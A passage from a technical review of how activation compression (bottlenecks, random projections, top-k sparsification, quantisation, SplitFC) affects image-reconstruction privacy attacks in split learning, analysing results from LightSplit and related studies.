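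Blocki and colleagues show that in some cases the random matrix can itself provide privacy. In their simplest example, a database is a list *B* of zeros and ones. Someone multiplies each entry by a different secret Gaussian random number and publishes the sum of the products. The sum is normally distributed with mean zero and variance ‖*B*‖², which here is the number of ones. Changing a zero to a one raises the variance by 1, and if the list already contains many ones, the distributions before and after the change are almost identical.

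This works only if the matrix stays secret and the data are large enough in every direction. If the list contains only zeros, the published sum is always zero, so a nonzero sum reveals that the list contains at least one 1. Blocki and colleagues handle such cases by altering the data in a fixed, public way before the projection. Their method also combines many people's records into summary statistics, whereas a split-learning client sends a separate payload for each image. *Randomness Efficient Fast-Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform with Applications in Differential Privacy and Compressed Sensing* (2014) shows that several well-known sparse matrices preserve distances but do not provide differential privacy in this way.

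Cihangiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that LightSplit has no formal privacy guarantee, and they suggest combining it with differential privacy where one is required. But in split learning, the client sends a new payload for every image in every epoch. The privacy losses add up, so each payload would need more noise than a single release would.

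## Reconstruction at 8, 16 and 32 times compression

The most direct measurements of how compression affects these attacks come from LightSplit, which Cihangiroglu and colleagues published in May 2026. They ran SDAR, FORA and UnSplit on uncompressed activations and on payloads that two compressors had made 8, 16 and 32 times smaller. With a trained channel bottleneck, the attacks often recovered about as much at 32 times compression as at 8. With a random projection, they usually recovered less with each increase in compression. But some of the low scores came from attacks that broke down, and those scores reveal little about what the payload contained.

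### The two compressors

Both compressors act on the output of the cut layer. In the channel bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution on the client reduces the number of channels and another on the server restores it. Both convolutions train with the rest of the network on the classification loss. Cihangiroglu and colleagues modelled this design on BottleNet++, an earlier scheme for compressing features sent between a device and a server, but left out its more elaborate coding.

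The bottleneck keeps the layout of the image. At level 4 of ResNet-20, the activation consists of 32 grids of 16×16 numbers. The client sends four such grids at 8 times compression and one at 32 times. Each number corresponds to a particular place in the image, so the single grid sent at 32 times compression has the same format as a greyscale thumbnail at half the image's width and height.

The random projection discards this layout, because every number in the payload *p* = *R*ᵀ*z* is a weighted sum of the whole activation *z*. The server multiplies the payload by *R* to return it to its original size, a step called the lift-back:

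*ẑ* = *Rp* = *RR*ᵀ*z*.

The result, *ẑ*, is the closest point to *z* in the *k*-dimensional subspace that *R* keeps. It has as many numbers as the original activation, so the server can reshape it into grids, but it is a poor copy. For an activation unrelated to *R*, the cosine similarity between *ẑ* and *z* is typically √(*k*/*d*), which is 0.35 at a ratio of 8, 0.25 at 16 and 0.18 at 32. Measured by the sum of squares, *ẑ* then contains 7, 15 or 31 times as much interference from other positions and channels as original signal.

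The copy is better than these figures suggest for two reasons. First, the client's layers adapt to *R* during training, which moves useful features into the subspace. Second, Cihangiroglu and colleagues build *R* from random numbers between 0 and 1. Because these are all positive, the subspace almost exactly contains the direction in which every number in the activation increases equally, so the average of those numbers is almost fully preserved.

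The projection *R* has no weights to train, but it is large. At level 4 and a ratio of 8, it has 8,192 × 1,024 entries, or about 8.4 million. The client's own layers have 29,424 weights at that cut, according to Zhu and colleagues, and the client's half of the bottleneck needs only 128, not counting any bias terms. A client could regenerate *R* from a short random seed instead of storing it, but would still have to multiply each activation by *R*.

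### How the attacks ran on the payload

Cihangiroglu and colleagues took the published code for each attack, kept its network, dataset and settings, and inserted a compressor at the cut. For the projection, the attacker knows *R*, applies the lift-back and runs the original attack on *ẑ*. In SDAR, the compressor follows both the client's layers and the substitute encoder, so that the two outputs are comparable. For the bottleneck, this does not specify whether the substitute encoder learns its own 1×1 convolution or shares the client's trained one, which a real server would not have.

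The table gives the payload sizes. The grid dimensions for FORA and UnSplit follow from the sizes of their activations and the networks they attack.

| Attack and cut | Activation | Numbers sent at 8, 16 and 32 | Channels left by the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR, level 4 | 32 grids of 16×16 (8,192 numbers) | 1,024 / 512 / 256 | 4 / 2 / 1 |
| SDAR, level 7 | 64 grids of 8×8 (4,096) | 512 / 256 / 128 | 8 / 4 / 2 |
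| FORA | 64 grids of 16×16 (16,384) | 2,048 / 1,024 / 512 | 8 / 4 / 2 |
| UnSplit, shallower cut | 8 grids of 12×12 (1,152) | 144 / 72 / 36 | 1 / not possible / not possible |
| UnSplit, deeper cut | 16 grids of 8×8 (1,024) | 128 / 64 / 32 | 2 / 1 / not possible |

The main text of LightSplit mixes up SDAR's two levels, but its appendix gives the sizes shown here. The uncompressed results also fit the appendix. In the U-shaped form, Cihangiroglu and colleagues obtained an MSE of 0.0076 at level 4 and 0.0232 at level 7. Zhu and colleagues had reported 0.0085 and 0.0247, with standard deviations of 0.0013 and 0.0009 over five runs. Without compression, SDAR therefore worked about as well in the new experiments as in the original ones.

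For SDAR and FORA, Cihangiroglu and colleagues report one result per setting and no measure of how much it would vary across repeated training runs. This matters most for small differences in results between neighbouring compression ratios. They also measured the accuracy lost to compression on different networks from those attacked, such as ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, where SDAR attacked ResNet-20. The accuracy and leakage figures listed side by side in their summary table therefore come from different trained clients.

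They tested the projection with and without within-class compaction, a training penalty that changes what the client's layers learn. Unless stated otherwise, the projection results below are without compaction, to show the effect of the projection alone.

### SDAR against the channel bottleneck

The table gives the SSIM of SDAR's reconstructions when the client uses a bottleneck. Lower values mean less measured leakage.

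| Form and cut | Uncompressed | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 | Ratio 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped, level 4 | 0.832 | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.667 |
| U-shaped, level 7 | 0.572 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.208 |
| Vanilla, level 4 | 0.794 | 0.685 | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| Vanilla, level 7 | 0.565 | 0.410 | 0.340 | 0.252 |

At level 4 in the U-shaped form, 8 times compression lowered the SSIM of the reconstructions by 0.154. Going from 8 to 32 times lowered it by only another 0.011, and the reconstructions were slightly better at 16 times than at 8. The MSE followed the same pattern, at 0.0185, 0.0173 and 0.0189 for 8, 16 and 32 times compression.

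The slight improvement at a ratio of 16 is weak evidence that more compression helped the attacker. The three errors differ by at most 0.0016, which is close to the standard deviation Zhu and colleagues found between repeated runs on uncompressed activations. Repeated attacks on compressed payloads may vary more. There is better evidence that reconstruction quality stayed roughly the same across the ratios, because the same pattern appears at level 4 in the vanilla form, where the SSIM was 0.685 at a ratio of 8 and 0.655 at 32. A client that increased the ratio from 8 to 32 would have cut its traffic by three-quarters but gained little or no measured privacy.

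The LPIPS scores are slightly more favourable to the client. At level 4 in the U-shaped form, LPIPS rose from 0.352 to 0.362 and then 0.419 as the ratio increased, and it also rose at each step in the vanilla form. SDAR's code does not save every reconstruction, so Cihangiroglu and colleagues had to calculate LPIPS afterwards from a saved grid of only 20 images, while the SSIM and MSE are averages over the client's whole dataset.

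The bottleneck's layout may explain the flat trend. A 16×16 grid can show the main shapes in a 32×32 photograph, and the classification loss does not penalise the bottleneck for passing them on. SDAR's decoder is also convolutional, so it can use each part of the grid to reconstruct the corresponding part of the picture.

Compression steadily reduced leakage at level 7 in the vanilla form. SSIM fell from 0.565 to 0.410, 0.340 and 0.252, MSE rose from 0.0219 to 0.0316, 0.0387 and 0.0475, and LPIPS also rose at every step. These are single runs, but the changes are large and every score shows less leakage. The results therefore don't support a general claim that a smaller payload gives no protection.

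The U-shaped result at the same cut looks different, partly because the attack was weaker there. The client's layers receive the same gradients in both forms, so payloads at the same cut and ratio should hold roughly as much information about the image. Without compression, SDAR's error was only 6% higher in the U-shaped form than in the vanilla form. At a ratio of 8 it was 55% higher (0.0489 against 0.0316), and at 32 the gap had almost disappeared (0.0486 against 0.0475). The U-shaped attack seems to have failed by a ratio of 8, when the payload still held detail that the vanilla attack could recover. The server's knowledge of the labels probably explains little of the gap at that ratio, since Zhu and colleagues found that giving labels to the decoder and discriminators made hardly any difference on uncompressed activations. In the vanilla form, the server also has the real final layers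 to train against, which may matter more once compression makes the substitute encoder harder to train.

### The cut can matter more than the number of values sent

In the same experiments, a bottleneck at level 4 with a ratio of 32 and one at level 7 with a ratio of 16 both sent 256 numbers per image. In the U-shaped form, SDAR's SSIM was 0.667 at level 4 and 0.274 at level 7. In the vanilla form, it was 0.655 and 0.340.

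An even more lopsided comparison is between the 256-number payload from level 4 and the full, uncompressed activation from level 7.

| Form | What the client sends | Numbers | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | level 4, bottleneck at 32 | 256 | 0.0189 | 0.667 | 0.419 |
| U-shaped | level 7, uncompressed | 4,096 | 0.0232 | 0.572 | 0.447 |
| Vanilla | level 4, bottleneck at 32 | 256 | 0.0198 | 0.655 | 0.401 |
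| Vanilla | level 7, uncompressed | 4,096 | 0.0219 | 0.565 | 0.442 |

In both forms, SDAR recovered more from the 256-number payload than from the 4,096-number one on all three scores. Some of the gaps in MSE and LPIPS are small enough to be due to chance, but the SSIM differs by about 0.09 both times. The smaller payload came from nine layers into the network and the larger from fifteen. By the fifteenth layer, the network had probably discarded or rearranged detail that the shallower payload still contained in a form the decoder could use.

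A compression ratio measures the payload's size only relative to that of the activation at the same cut. A client choosing between two designs cannot assume that the one with the higher ratio, or even the one with the smaller payload, leaks less.

### SDAR against the random projection

With the projection, SDAR's SSIM fell at every step in both forms and at both cuts.

| Form and cut | Uncompressed | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 | Ratio 32 |
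|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped, level 4 | 0.832 | 0.524 | 0.465 | 0.347 |
| U-shaped, level 7 | 0.572 | 0.360 | 0.168 | 0.084 |
| Vanilla, level 4 | 0.794 | 0.495 | 0.425 | 0.382 |
| Vanilla, level 7 | 0.565 | 0.342 | 0.330 | 0.250 |

At level 4, the projection gave much lower SSIM than the bottleneck at the same ratio, but the difference in pixel error was smaller. In the U-shaped form, the MSE was 0.0163, 0.0182 and 0.0243 at ratios of 8, 16 and 32, so the projection did clearly better than the bottleneck only at 32. The reconstructions had lost more structure than overall brightness and colour. Cihangiroglu and colleagues observe that SDAR could still recover the object's shape at a ratio of 8.

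The main comparison of the two compressors uses level 4, where the projection does best. At level 7 in the U-shaped form with a ratio of 8, the bottleneck gave more protection, with an SSIM of 0.268 against 0.360 for the projection and an MSE of 0.0489 against 0.0303. In the vanilla form at a ratio of 32, the SSIM was nearly the same for both (0.252 and 0.250), and the bottleneck had the higher MSE (0.0475 against 0.0377). A client that splits its network at a deeper layer therefore has little reason to expect the projection to leak less.

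The scores at level 7 in the U-shaped form are very low because the attack failed to extract information that was largely still there. At a ratio of 32, SDAR's MSE against the projection was 0.0998, considerably worse than the error of about 0.065 that an attacker would get on CIFAR-10 by ignoring the payload and guessing a flat mid-grey square. In the vanilla form, the same attack at the same cut and ratio had an error of 0.0377.

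Cihangiroglu and colleagues ran the attack with the settings released for uncompressed activations, which may work poorly on compressed payloads. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that a real server could save the payloads and search for better settings. The U-shaped scores at level 7 come from an untuned attack, so they probably overstate the protection.

The projection also shows a small reversal at level 7 in the vanilla form, where the MSE fell from 0.0322 at a ratio of 8 to 0.0294 at 16, although the SSIM and LPIPS both moved slightly in the client's favour. The MSE difference is about one to two of the standard deviations Zhu and colleagues reported, so it could easily be due to chance.

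### UnSplit returned blank images

UnSplit attacked a small classifier trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. At the shallower cut, the projection raised the attack's foreground MSE by 27% on MNIST and by 8% or 9% on Fashion-MNIST, whatever the compression ratio.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues interpret the constant figure as a plateau set by the rank of *R*, the number of dimensions it keeps. But the error barely changed across the three ratios, although the rank was 144, 72 or 36. Stranger still, every MNIST run with within-class compaction had a whole-image MSE of 0.1656, an SSIM of 0.1278 and an LPIPS of 0.6813, at both cuts and at every ratio. This was true even when the client's network had failed to train and classified digits no better than chance.

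UnSplit's scores were identical because the attack had collapsed and returned the same output for any payload. Cihangiroglu and colleagues report that the recovered images were uniformly black, whereas successful reconstructions would differ at least slightly between clients that had learned different layers. They repeated the attack with five more random matrices at a ratio of 8 and got the same scores. This was the only reconstruction attack they repeated with other matrices, and the repeats add no information about the projection because the attack had collapsed.

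The attack on uncompressed activations was not strong either. At the shallower cut, its MNIST reconstructions had an MSE of 0.13, so a typical pixel was off by 36% of the brightness range. Their SSIM was only 0.18, and on Fashion-MNIST it was 0.06. The sample images showed recognisable outlines of digits and clothes, so the attack recovered something, but much less than LightSplit suggests when it describes the MNIST reconstructions as nearly pixel-perfect.

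For the bottleneck at the same cut, the foreground error differed from that of the uncompressed attack by +3%, −3% and +8% on MNIST at 8, 16 and 32 times compression, and by +6%, +8% and −7% on Fashion-MNIST. The activation at this cut has only eight channels, so a bottleneck that sends one whole channel reaches a ratio of 8 and cannot go further. Cihangiroglu and colleagues say they used the nearest number of channels when a ratio was impossible. If they did so here, all three runs sent the same amount of data, and the differences reflect chance variation in the attack, including the two negative ones that would otherwise suggest compression increased leakage.

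At the deeper cut, UnSplit mostly failed even without compression, so the results there can't show what either compressor protects.

### FORA with a substitute decoder and a reference decoder

FORA provides the most useful comparison because Cihangiroglu and colleagues applied two decoders to each payload, a substitute that a real server could train and a reference trained on true pairs of payloads and private images.

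| Payload | Substitute: SSIM | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Reference: SSIM | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | −0.42 | 7.20 | 0.467 | 0.940 | 28.02 | 0.083 |
| Bottleneck, 8 | 0.61 | 15.61 | 0.383 | 0.917 | 26.27 | 0.122 |
| Bottleneck, 16 | −0.37 | 5.51 | 0.615 | 0.890 | 24.87 | 0.151 |
| Bottleneck, 32 | 0.58 | 15.81 | 0.365 | 0.827 | 22.42 | 0.214 |
| Projection, 8 | 0.04 | 9.77 | 0.628 | 0.440 | 17.70 | 0.513 |
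| Projection, 16 | 0.03 | 9.39 | 0.639 | 0.376 | 16.89 | 0.527 |
| Projection, 32 | 0.03 | 9.57 | 0.636 | 0.314 | 16.27 | 0.551 |

Against the bottleneck, the substitute decoder's LPIPS went from 0.467 without compression to 0.383, 0.615 and 0.365 at ratios of 8, 16 and 32. A client that relied on this score would conclude that a ratio of 16 was by far the safest and that a ratio of 32 leaked more than no compression. The reference decoder's SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR all worsened with each increase in compression, as expected. Its SSIM fell from 0.940 without compression to 0.917, 0.890 and 0.827.

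So the payload contained less recoverable information as the client compressed it further, but the decline was gradual. The swings in the substitute decoder's results had a different cause, probably the substitute encoder. If that encoder approximates the client's layers badly, the decoder reconstructs inputs poorly from the client's payload, however much information the payload contains.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues attribute the negative SSIM scores to a shift in average colour, from about 115 in the real images to about 130 in the reconstructions, on a scale from 0 to 255. A shift of that size alone would leave a PSNR of about 25 dB, but the two affected runs had 7.20 and 5.51 dB, so the shift doesn't explain most of the error.

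A reversal of light and dark fits the numbers better. In a photographic negative, each pixel is off by twice its distance from mid-grey, so the squared error is four times that of a flat mid-grey square. On CIFAR-10 this gives a PSNR of about 6 dB, close to both scores. Negatives would also explain why Cihangiroglu and colleagues could still identify the subject in the uncompressed reconstruction they show, despite its SSIM of −0.42. A server that matches only the distribution of activations risks this sign error.

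If this explanation is right, the substitute decoder's results depended mainly on whether the encoder got the sign right. The two runs with a positive SSIM of about 0.6 had an LPIPS of 0.383 and 0.365, and the two with a negative SSIM had 0.467 and 0.615. Compression ratios of 8 and 32 gave nearly the same result, and 16 was worse because that run produced negatives, which another run at 16 might not have done. The server's operator would probably recognise a negative and invert it, so the scores understate what those two attacks recovered.

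Cihangiroglu and colleagues report percentages relative to an uncompressed run in which the attack performed unusually poorly, with an LPIPS of 0.467. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, FORA's LPIPS on uncompressed CIFAR-10 activations was 0.120, 0.252 and 0.381 at the first three cuts, and only the deepest cut had a score above 0.467, at 0.628. The finding that the bottleneck at a ratio of 8 leaks 18% more than no compression therefore probably reflects the attack's failure on the uncompressed run. With the reference decoder, leakage at that ratio was slightly lower than without compression. The weak baseline also makes the projection's advantage over no compression, a 34% to 37% higher LPIPS, look smaller than it would against a successful attack.

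### How much the bottleneck still reveals

At 32 times compression, the bottleneck sends 512 numbers for an image with 3,072. The reference decoder's PSNR of 22.42 dB means a typical pixel was off by about 8% of the brightness range, compared with 4% without compression. Shrinking the payload to 1/32 of its size raised the squared error to 3.6 times its uncompressed value.

These reconstructions were about as accurate as those *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports for the real attack on uncompressed activations at its second cut, which had a PSNR of 22.19 dB and an SSIM of 0.830. The 32-fold bottleneck therefore reduced accuracy for an attacker with true pairs about as much as having to imitate the client reduced it for an attacker without them. The comparison is approximate because the two clients were trained separately, but it suggests that an attacker with a better substitute client could still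 recover clear images from the compressed payload.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues call the reference decoder's result a ceiling on leakage, but a better decoder could recover more. The reference decoder may also have had an unrealistic advantage, since it was trained on the client's own images and could have memorised some of them. Even so, it was the same kind of decoder at every ratio and did not depend on an imitation of the client, so its steadily declining scores are better evidence about the payload than the substitute decoder's erratic ones.

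### The projection and a decoder that does not suit it

The reference decoder did much worse against the projection. Its SSIM dropped from 0.940 to 0.440 at a ratio of 8, then more slowly to 0.376 at 16 and 0.314 at 32. The bottleneck and the projection both send 2,048 numbers at a ratio of 8, yet the SSIM was 0.917 for the bottleneck and 0.440 for the projection, so the number of values sent cannot explain the difference.

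The projected payload may actually contain less detail about the image. A random subspace is chosen without regard to what it preserves, whereas the bottleneck can learn combinations of channels that preserve a great deal. The client's layers may also have adapted differently to each compressor, so the difference might not come only from the final compression step.

The other possibility is that FORA's decoder is poorly suited to decoding a projection. It consists of transposed convolutions, which apply the same small filters across the whole grid. This works for a bottleneck, where neighbouring numbers describe neighbouring parts of the picture. After a projection and lift-back, each number also contains interference from every other position and channel. *R* determines that interference exactly, but separating it from the signal requires a different combination of weights at each position,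 which shared local filters can't provide.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues recognise this problem for the server's classifier, which is also convolutional. They offer a second version of LightSplit in which a small fully connected network replaces the fixed lift-back and learns to turn the payload into grids that the classifier can use. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 8, this version recovered about half of the accuracy lost with the fixed one. But in all their reconstruction attacks, the attacker uses the fixed lift-back rather than a learned network, and then the decoder designed for ordinary activations.

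The client sends the same kind of payload whichever lift-back the server uses, so an attacker could put a fully connected network in front of the decoder. This network could not restore the information *R* discarded, but it could make better use of what remains. The attacker could also use an image generator to search for pictures that match the payload. Until someone tests these options, the reference decoder's scores for the projection are only a lower bound on what an attacker with true pairs could recover, which could be considerably more.

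Even the existing decoder recovered some of the input at a compression ratio of 32. Its PSNR was 16.27 dB, a squared error of about 0.024, which is almost the same as SDAR's error on the uncompressed level 7 activation in the U-shaped form. Its SSIM was much lower, at 0.314 compared with SDAR's 0.572, which suggests roughly correct colours and brightness but little clear structure.

No one appears to have independently repeated these experiments yet. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026), which appeared three months after LightSplit, tests a different compressor and lets its attackers query the client's layers or compute gradients through them. Its results therefore do not show how well a server in ordinary split learning could attack a bottleneck or a projection.

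## Sparse, quantised and batch-packed activations

A client that uses no bottleneck or projection can still cut its traffic by sending only the largest numbers in each activation, rounding every number to a few bits, or sending the sum of several images' activations. Engineers designed these methods to save bandwidth, and researchers have studied their leakage much less than their accuracy. The best evidence on leakage is for clients that send only the largest numbers. Most of what an attacker recovers there comes from which numbers the client kept, and very little from their values.

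### Top-k sparsification

Top-k sparsification keeps the *k* numbers of largest magnitude in an activation and sets the rest to zero. The client sends the positions of these numbers along with their values so the server can put them back in place. The positions differ from image to image and show which features respond most strongly to each input. Cihangiroglu and colleagues object to top-k for this reason, but they did not test an attack on it.

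In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (August 2026), Hoefler, Mueller and Samek cut a trained ResNet-18 partway through and ran its early layers on 64×64-pixel photographs from TinyImageNet. Each activation consists of 128 grids of 8×8, or 8,192 numbers. In the main experiments, the client kept the largest 5%, or 409 numbers.

The attacker in this work acts at inference time and can query the client's layers or compute gradients through them, so the results resemble those of a reference decoder.

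To compare leakage with traffic, Hoefler and colleagues count the bits in each part of the payload. Let ρ = *k*/*d* be the share of numbers the client keeps, and let *b* be the number of bits per value. Naming one set of *k* positions out of *d* takes about *d* · H₂(ρ) bits, where

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

Dividing the whole payload by *d* gives the rate in bits per dimension (this *R* is unrelated to the projection matrix):

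*R* = H₂(ρ) + ρ*b*.

With ρ = 0.05 and *b* = 16, the positions take 0.29 bits per dimension and the values take 0.80, for a total of 1.09. The full activation uses 16 bits per dimension, so traffic falls by a factor of about 15. The compression ratio *d*/*k* is 20, but it excludes the positions. For one photograph, the positions take about 2,350 bits, compared with 98,304 for the raw pixels.

### Values without positions, and positions without values

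Hoefler and colleagues then built payloads that contained only the positions or only the values. For the first kind, they replaced every kept value with a 1. For the second, they scattered the kept values over positions drawn at random for each image. They trained a separate decoder for each kind of payload on auxiliary images. The table gives averages over five runs on TinyImageNet.

| What the server receives | Bits per dimension | SSIM | Classifier's accuracy |
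|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 16 | 0.559 | 53.1% |
| Largest 5%, with positions | 1.09 | 0.435 | 52.2% |
| Positions only | 0.29 | 0.428 | 49.8% |
| Positions only, shuffled in 4×4 blocks | 0.29 | 0.295 | 18.6% |
| Values on random positions | 1.09 | 0.145 | 16.2% |
| Random positions, no values | 0.29 | 0.142 | 15.5% |

An attacker who ignored the payload and always returned the average image would score 0.145, so the last two rows show no recovery. The full activation scores 0.414 above that baseline, and the top-k payload scores 0.290 above it. Sparsification removed 93% of the traffic but only 30% of the measurable leakage. Then deleting all the remaining values made almost no further difference to the leakage.

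The positions reveal so much because each channel responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge or a texture, and each place in its grid corresponds to an area of the picture. A kept position therefore shows that a particular pattern was strong in a particular area. Reconstruction depends on both the pattern and the area. The SSIM fell to 0.136 when Hoefler and colleagues shuffled the channels for each image but left the layout within each grid alone, and to 0.132 when they kept the channels in order but shuffled the places within each grid.

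However, reconstruction does not require information about which channels were most active overall. In another test, every channel kept the same number of values, which removed that information from the payload. The positions alone still gave an SSIM of 0.368, compared with 0.392 for positions and values together.

Values on random positions may have scored low because a convolutional decoder is badly suited to misplaced values. Hoefler and colleagues tested this explanation with two decoders designed for unordered lists, each with at least nine times as many weights as the decoder for positions. Neither did better than the average image. When the positions are correct, adding the values improves the score slightly, by 0.007 on TinyImageNet and 0.020 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs.

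The accuracy figures for the random controls are odd. Positions chosen independently of the image cannot reveal its class, so a 200-class classifier should be right about 0.5% of the time, not 15.5%. The decoders don't use the classifier's output, so this does not affect the SSIM scores, but it makes the accuracy column less reliable.

Leakage fell slowly as fewer numbers were kept. Sending only 2% of positions, without values, took 0.14 bits per dimension, or about 1,150 bits per photograph, and the SSIM was still 0.349. Including the values also made little difference at other cuts of ResNet-18 and in three other networks.

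### Recognising people from positions

Hoefler and colleagues repeated the attack on FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs, at 48×48 pixels. They used FaceNet, a face-recognition network, to compare each reconstruction with a gallery containing one photograph of each of 211 people. The gallery never included the photograph under attack. A random guess would pick the right person 0.47% of the time.

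| What the server receives | SSIM | Right person ranked first | Right person in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.840 | 38.4% | 63.5% |
| Largest 5%, with positions | 0.754 | 24.9% | 51.3% |
| Positions only | 0.751 | 24.5% | 49.5% |
| Positions only, shuffled in blocks | 0.501 | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| Values on random positions | 0.290 | 1.1% | 11.6% |

In these runs, the decoder's training data could have included other photographs of the same people, so it could have reproduced memorised faces. Hoefler and colleagues therefore trained it on 60% of the people in the dataset and tested it on the rest. From positions alone, FaceNet still ranked the right person first in 20.8% of cases and in the top five in 45.3%. This indicates that most of the recognition came from the payload rather than memorisation.

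SSIM is a poor guide to the risk of identification because cropped portraits resemble one another, so a reconstruction can score fairly well without looking like anyone in particular. Sparsification lowered SSIM by a tenth but cut the share of people ranked first by more than a third, so it protected identity better than SSIM suggests. Shuffling the positions made the decoder produce something close to a generic face, and almost no one was recognised even though SSIM was still 0.501.

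### Optimisation misses what the decoder finds

The second attacker in the study uses white-box optimisation and no auxiliary images. It starts from a nearly grey image and adjusts the pixels over 1,500 to 2,000 steps until the client's layers produce a matching payload. A total-variation penalty keeps the image smooth. When the payload contains only positions, the attacker raises the candidate image's activations at those positions and lowers its strongest activations elsewhere.

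On faces, the SSIM scores were:

| What the server receives | White-box optimisation | Learned decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.516 | 0.840 |
| Largest 5%, with positions | 0.436 | 0.754 |
| Positions only | 0.076 | 0.751 |

The optimisation attack scored only 0.076 on the true positions, compared with 0.143 on random positions, which contain no information about the image. Its low score shows that the attack failed, not that the positions are safe. A client that tested its payload only with this attack would wrongly conclude that deleting the values had removed nearly all the leakage. The decoder has learned from thousands of photographs which faces go with which positions, whereas the optimiser relies only on the assumption that images tend to be smooth. Hoefler and colleagues suggest that searching with an image generator, as some of the attacks described earlier do, might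 narrow the gap.

The decoder's advantage depends on how much training data it has. With 100 auxiliary images, it reached an SSIM of 0.173 on TinyImageNet positions. Hoefler and colleagues emphasise that this beats optimisation, which scored 0.059, but it barely beats the average image. With 100,000 images, the decoder reached 0.414. A decoder trained on classes separate from the client's did just as well.

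### What changes during training

A server in split learning would have to train a substitute encoder before it could train such a decoder. That could make the attack harder, because the substitute would need to rank the 8,192 numbers in nearly the same order as the client's layers do, and a small error near the cutoff changes which positions are kept. But the client would train with sparsification in place, and its layers might learn to put more information into the positions. The study tested neither effect, and LightSplit's experiments with SDAR, FORA and UnSplit did not include top-k.

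The setup also favoured the attacker because, by default, the decoder trained on the full training split of the dataset that the private images came from. The traffic figures are calculated upper limits, not measurements of a working system. A good codec would use regularities in the positions to encode them in fewer bits, so the leakage per bit could be even higher.

If the same positions were used for every image, they would reveal nothing about the image, but the values would still leak information. Fixing the positions also lowers accuracy. When Hoefler and colleagues applied a fixed mask to their trained network, accuracy fell to 11% at 3.2 bits per dimension. Using only the positions, without values, gave 44% at 0.47 bits when the positions varied with the image. Retraining the network around the fixed mask would probably help, but it might not close the gap. In *Reducing Communication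 for Split Learning by Randomized Top-k Sparsification*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-100 at about 3% of the original traffic. Accuracy was 55.5% with fixed positions and 62.2% with top-k.

### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation sends every number but rounds it to one of 2ᵇ levels. It leaves *k* equal to *d*, so the compression ratio *d*/*k* stays at 1 even though the traffic falls. With four bits, each number takes one of 16 levels, and the payload is a quarter of its 16-bit size.

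Quantising the activations removed very little leakage in experiments by Hoefler and colleagues. Reconstructions on TinyImageNet had an SSIM of 0.538, compared with 0.559 from the full 16-bit activations. This is probably because rounding changes each number only slightly and the decoder combines thousands of them, so many of the errors cancel out.

Rounding harmed the classifier more, reducing its accuracy from 53% to about 45%. Hoefler and colleagues compare this with sparse payloads of similar accuracy, which had an SSIM of 0.499 with values and 0.481 without. But a client would have little reason to choose those payloads. On this network, top-k, keeping the largest 5% of numbers, still leaked a great deal, but it gave higher accuracy (52.2%), a lower SSIM (0.435) and about a quarter of the traffic of 4-bit quantisation.

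The loss of accuracy is smaller when the network trains with quantised activations from the start. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Zheng and colleagues, accuracy was 67.2% without compression, 66.0% with four bits and 53.6% with two. They quantised the activations but left the gradients at full precision, because rounding the gradients hurt accuracy much more. They did not test any attack on the quantised activations.

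### Randomised top-k

Zheng and colleagues' method, randomised top-k, changes which positions the client sends during training. Under plain top-k, a number that starts out small is rarely sent. When it isn't sent, it receives no gradient, so it may stay small for the rest of training even if it could have become useful. In the randomised version, the client makes *k* selections, each with probability 1 − α of coming from the *k* largest numbers and α of coming from the others. The payload still consists of *k* values and their positions.

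Zheng and colleagues cut ResNet-20 at its last layer and kept three of the activation's 128 numbers. With α = 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 65.3%, compared with 62.2% for plain top-k.

They also measured leakage, using a decoder trained on true pairs of payload and image. The reconstruction error was higher for randomised top-k than for plain top-k at all three values of α they tried, and much higher than without compression. The reconstructed images were very blurry. This is encouraging for the client, but keeping only three numbers from the last layer is an extreme case. There are 341,376 ways to choose three positions out of 128, so the positions carry at most 18.4 bits. In the study by Hoefler and colleagues, the positions could carry about 2,350 bits.

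The randomness also doesn't hide much by itself. With α = 0.1, about 368 of the 409 positions in the TinyImageNet example would still hold the largest numbers. The client also selects at random only during training. During inference it uses plain top-k, so any remaining advantage must come from what the network has learned.

### SplitFC

Top-k chooses positions separately for each image. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-Efficient Split Learning via Adaptive Feature-Wise Compression*, choose them once for a whole batch. Their method, SplitFC, arranges the batch as a table with one row per image and one column per number in the activation. It then compresses the columns in two steps:

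1. The client measures how much each column varies across the batch, after rescaling each channel to run from 0 to 1. It drops columns at random, with a higher probability for those that vary less, and scales up the survivors to compensate.
2. It quantises the columns that remain. Columns with a wide range get more levels. For columns with a narrow range, the client sends only the average over the batch, and the server uses that average for every image.

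The client also sends a list of the remaining columns, which takes one bit per column. The server returns gradients only for those columns, so downlink traffic shrinks too.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, each activation had 6,144 numbers and each batch had 256 images. SplitFC reached 71.2% accuracy at 0.2 bits per number, 160 times less than the usual 32, compared with 73.2% without compression. Top-k reached only 43.0% at the same budget. With 320-fold compression, SplitFC still reached 67.7%.

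Like top-k, SplitFC reveals which positions the client keeps, and Cihangiroglu and colleagues criticise it for this. But SplitFC's list is the same for all 256 images in the batch, so, unlike top-k's, it shows only which features varied within the batch, not which image had which feature. The list takes up 24 bits per image, out of a budget of about 1,230. The columns that SplitFC replaces with an average also contain nothing that distinguishes one image from another.

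The values in the other columns are a more serious concern because SplitFC favours the features that differ most between images, and a decoder can use those differences to tell the images apart. The small payload does not guarantee privacy either, since Hoefler and colleagues' decoder reached an SSIM of 0.349 from about 1,150 bits, though on a different network. Oh and colleagues measured accuracy and traffic but not leakage, so how much a decoder could recover from SplitFC is unknown.

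### C3-SL: several activations in one payload

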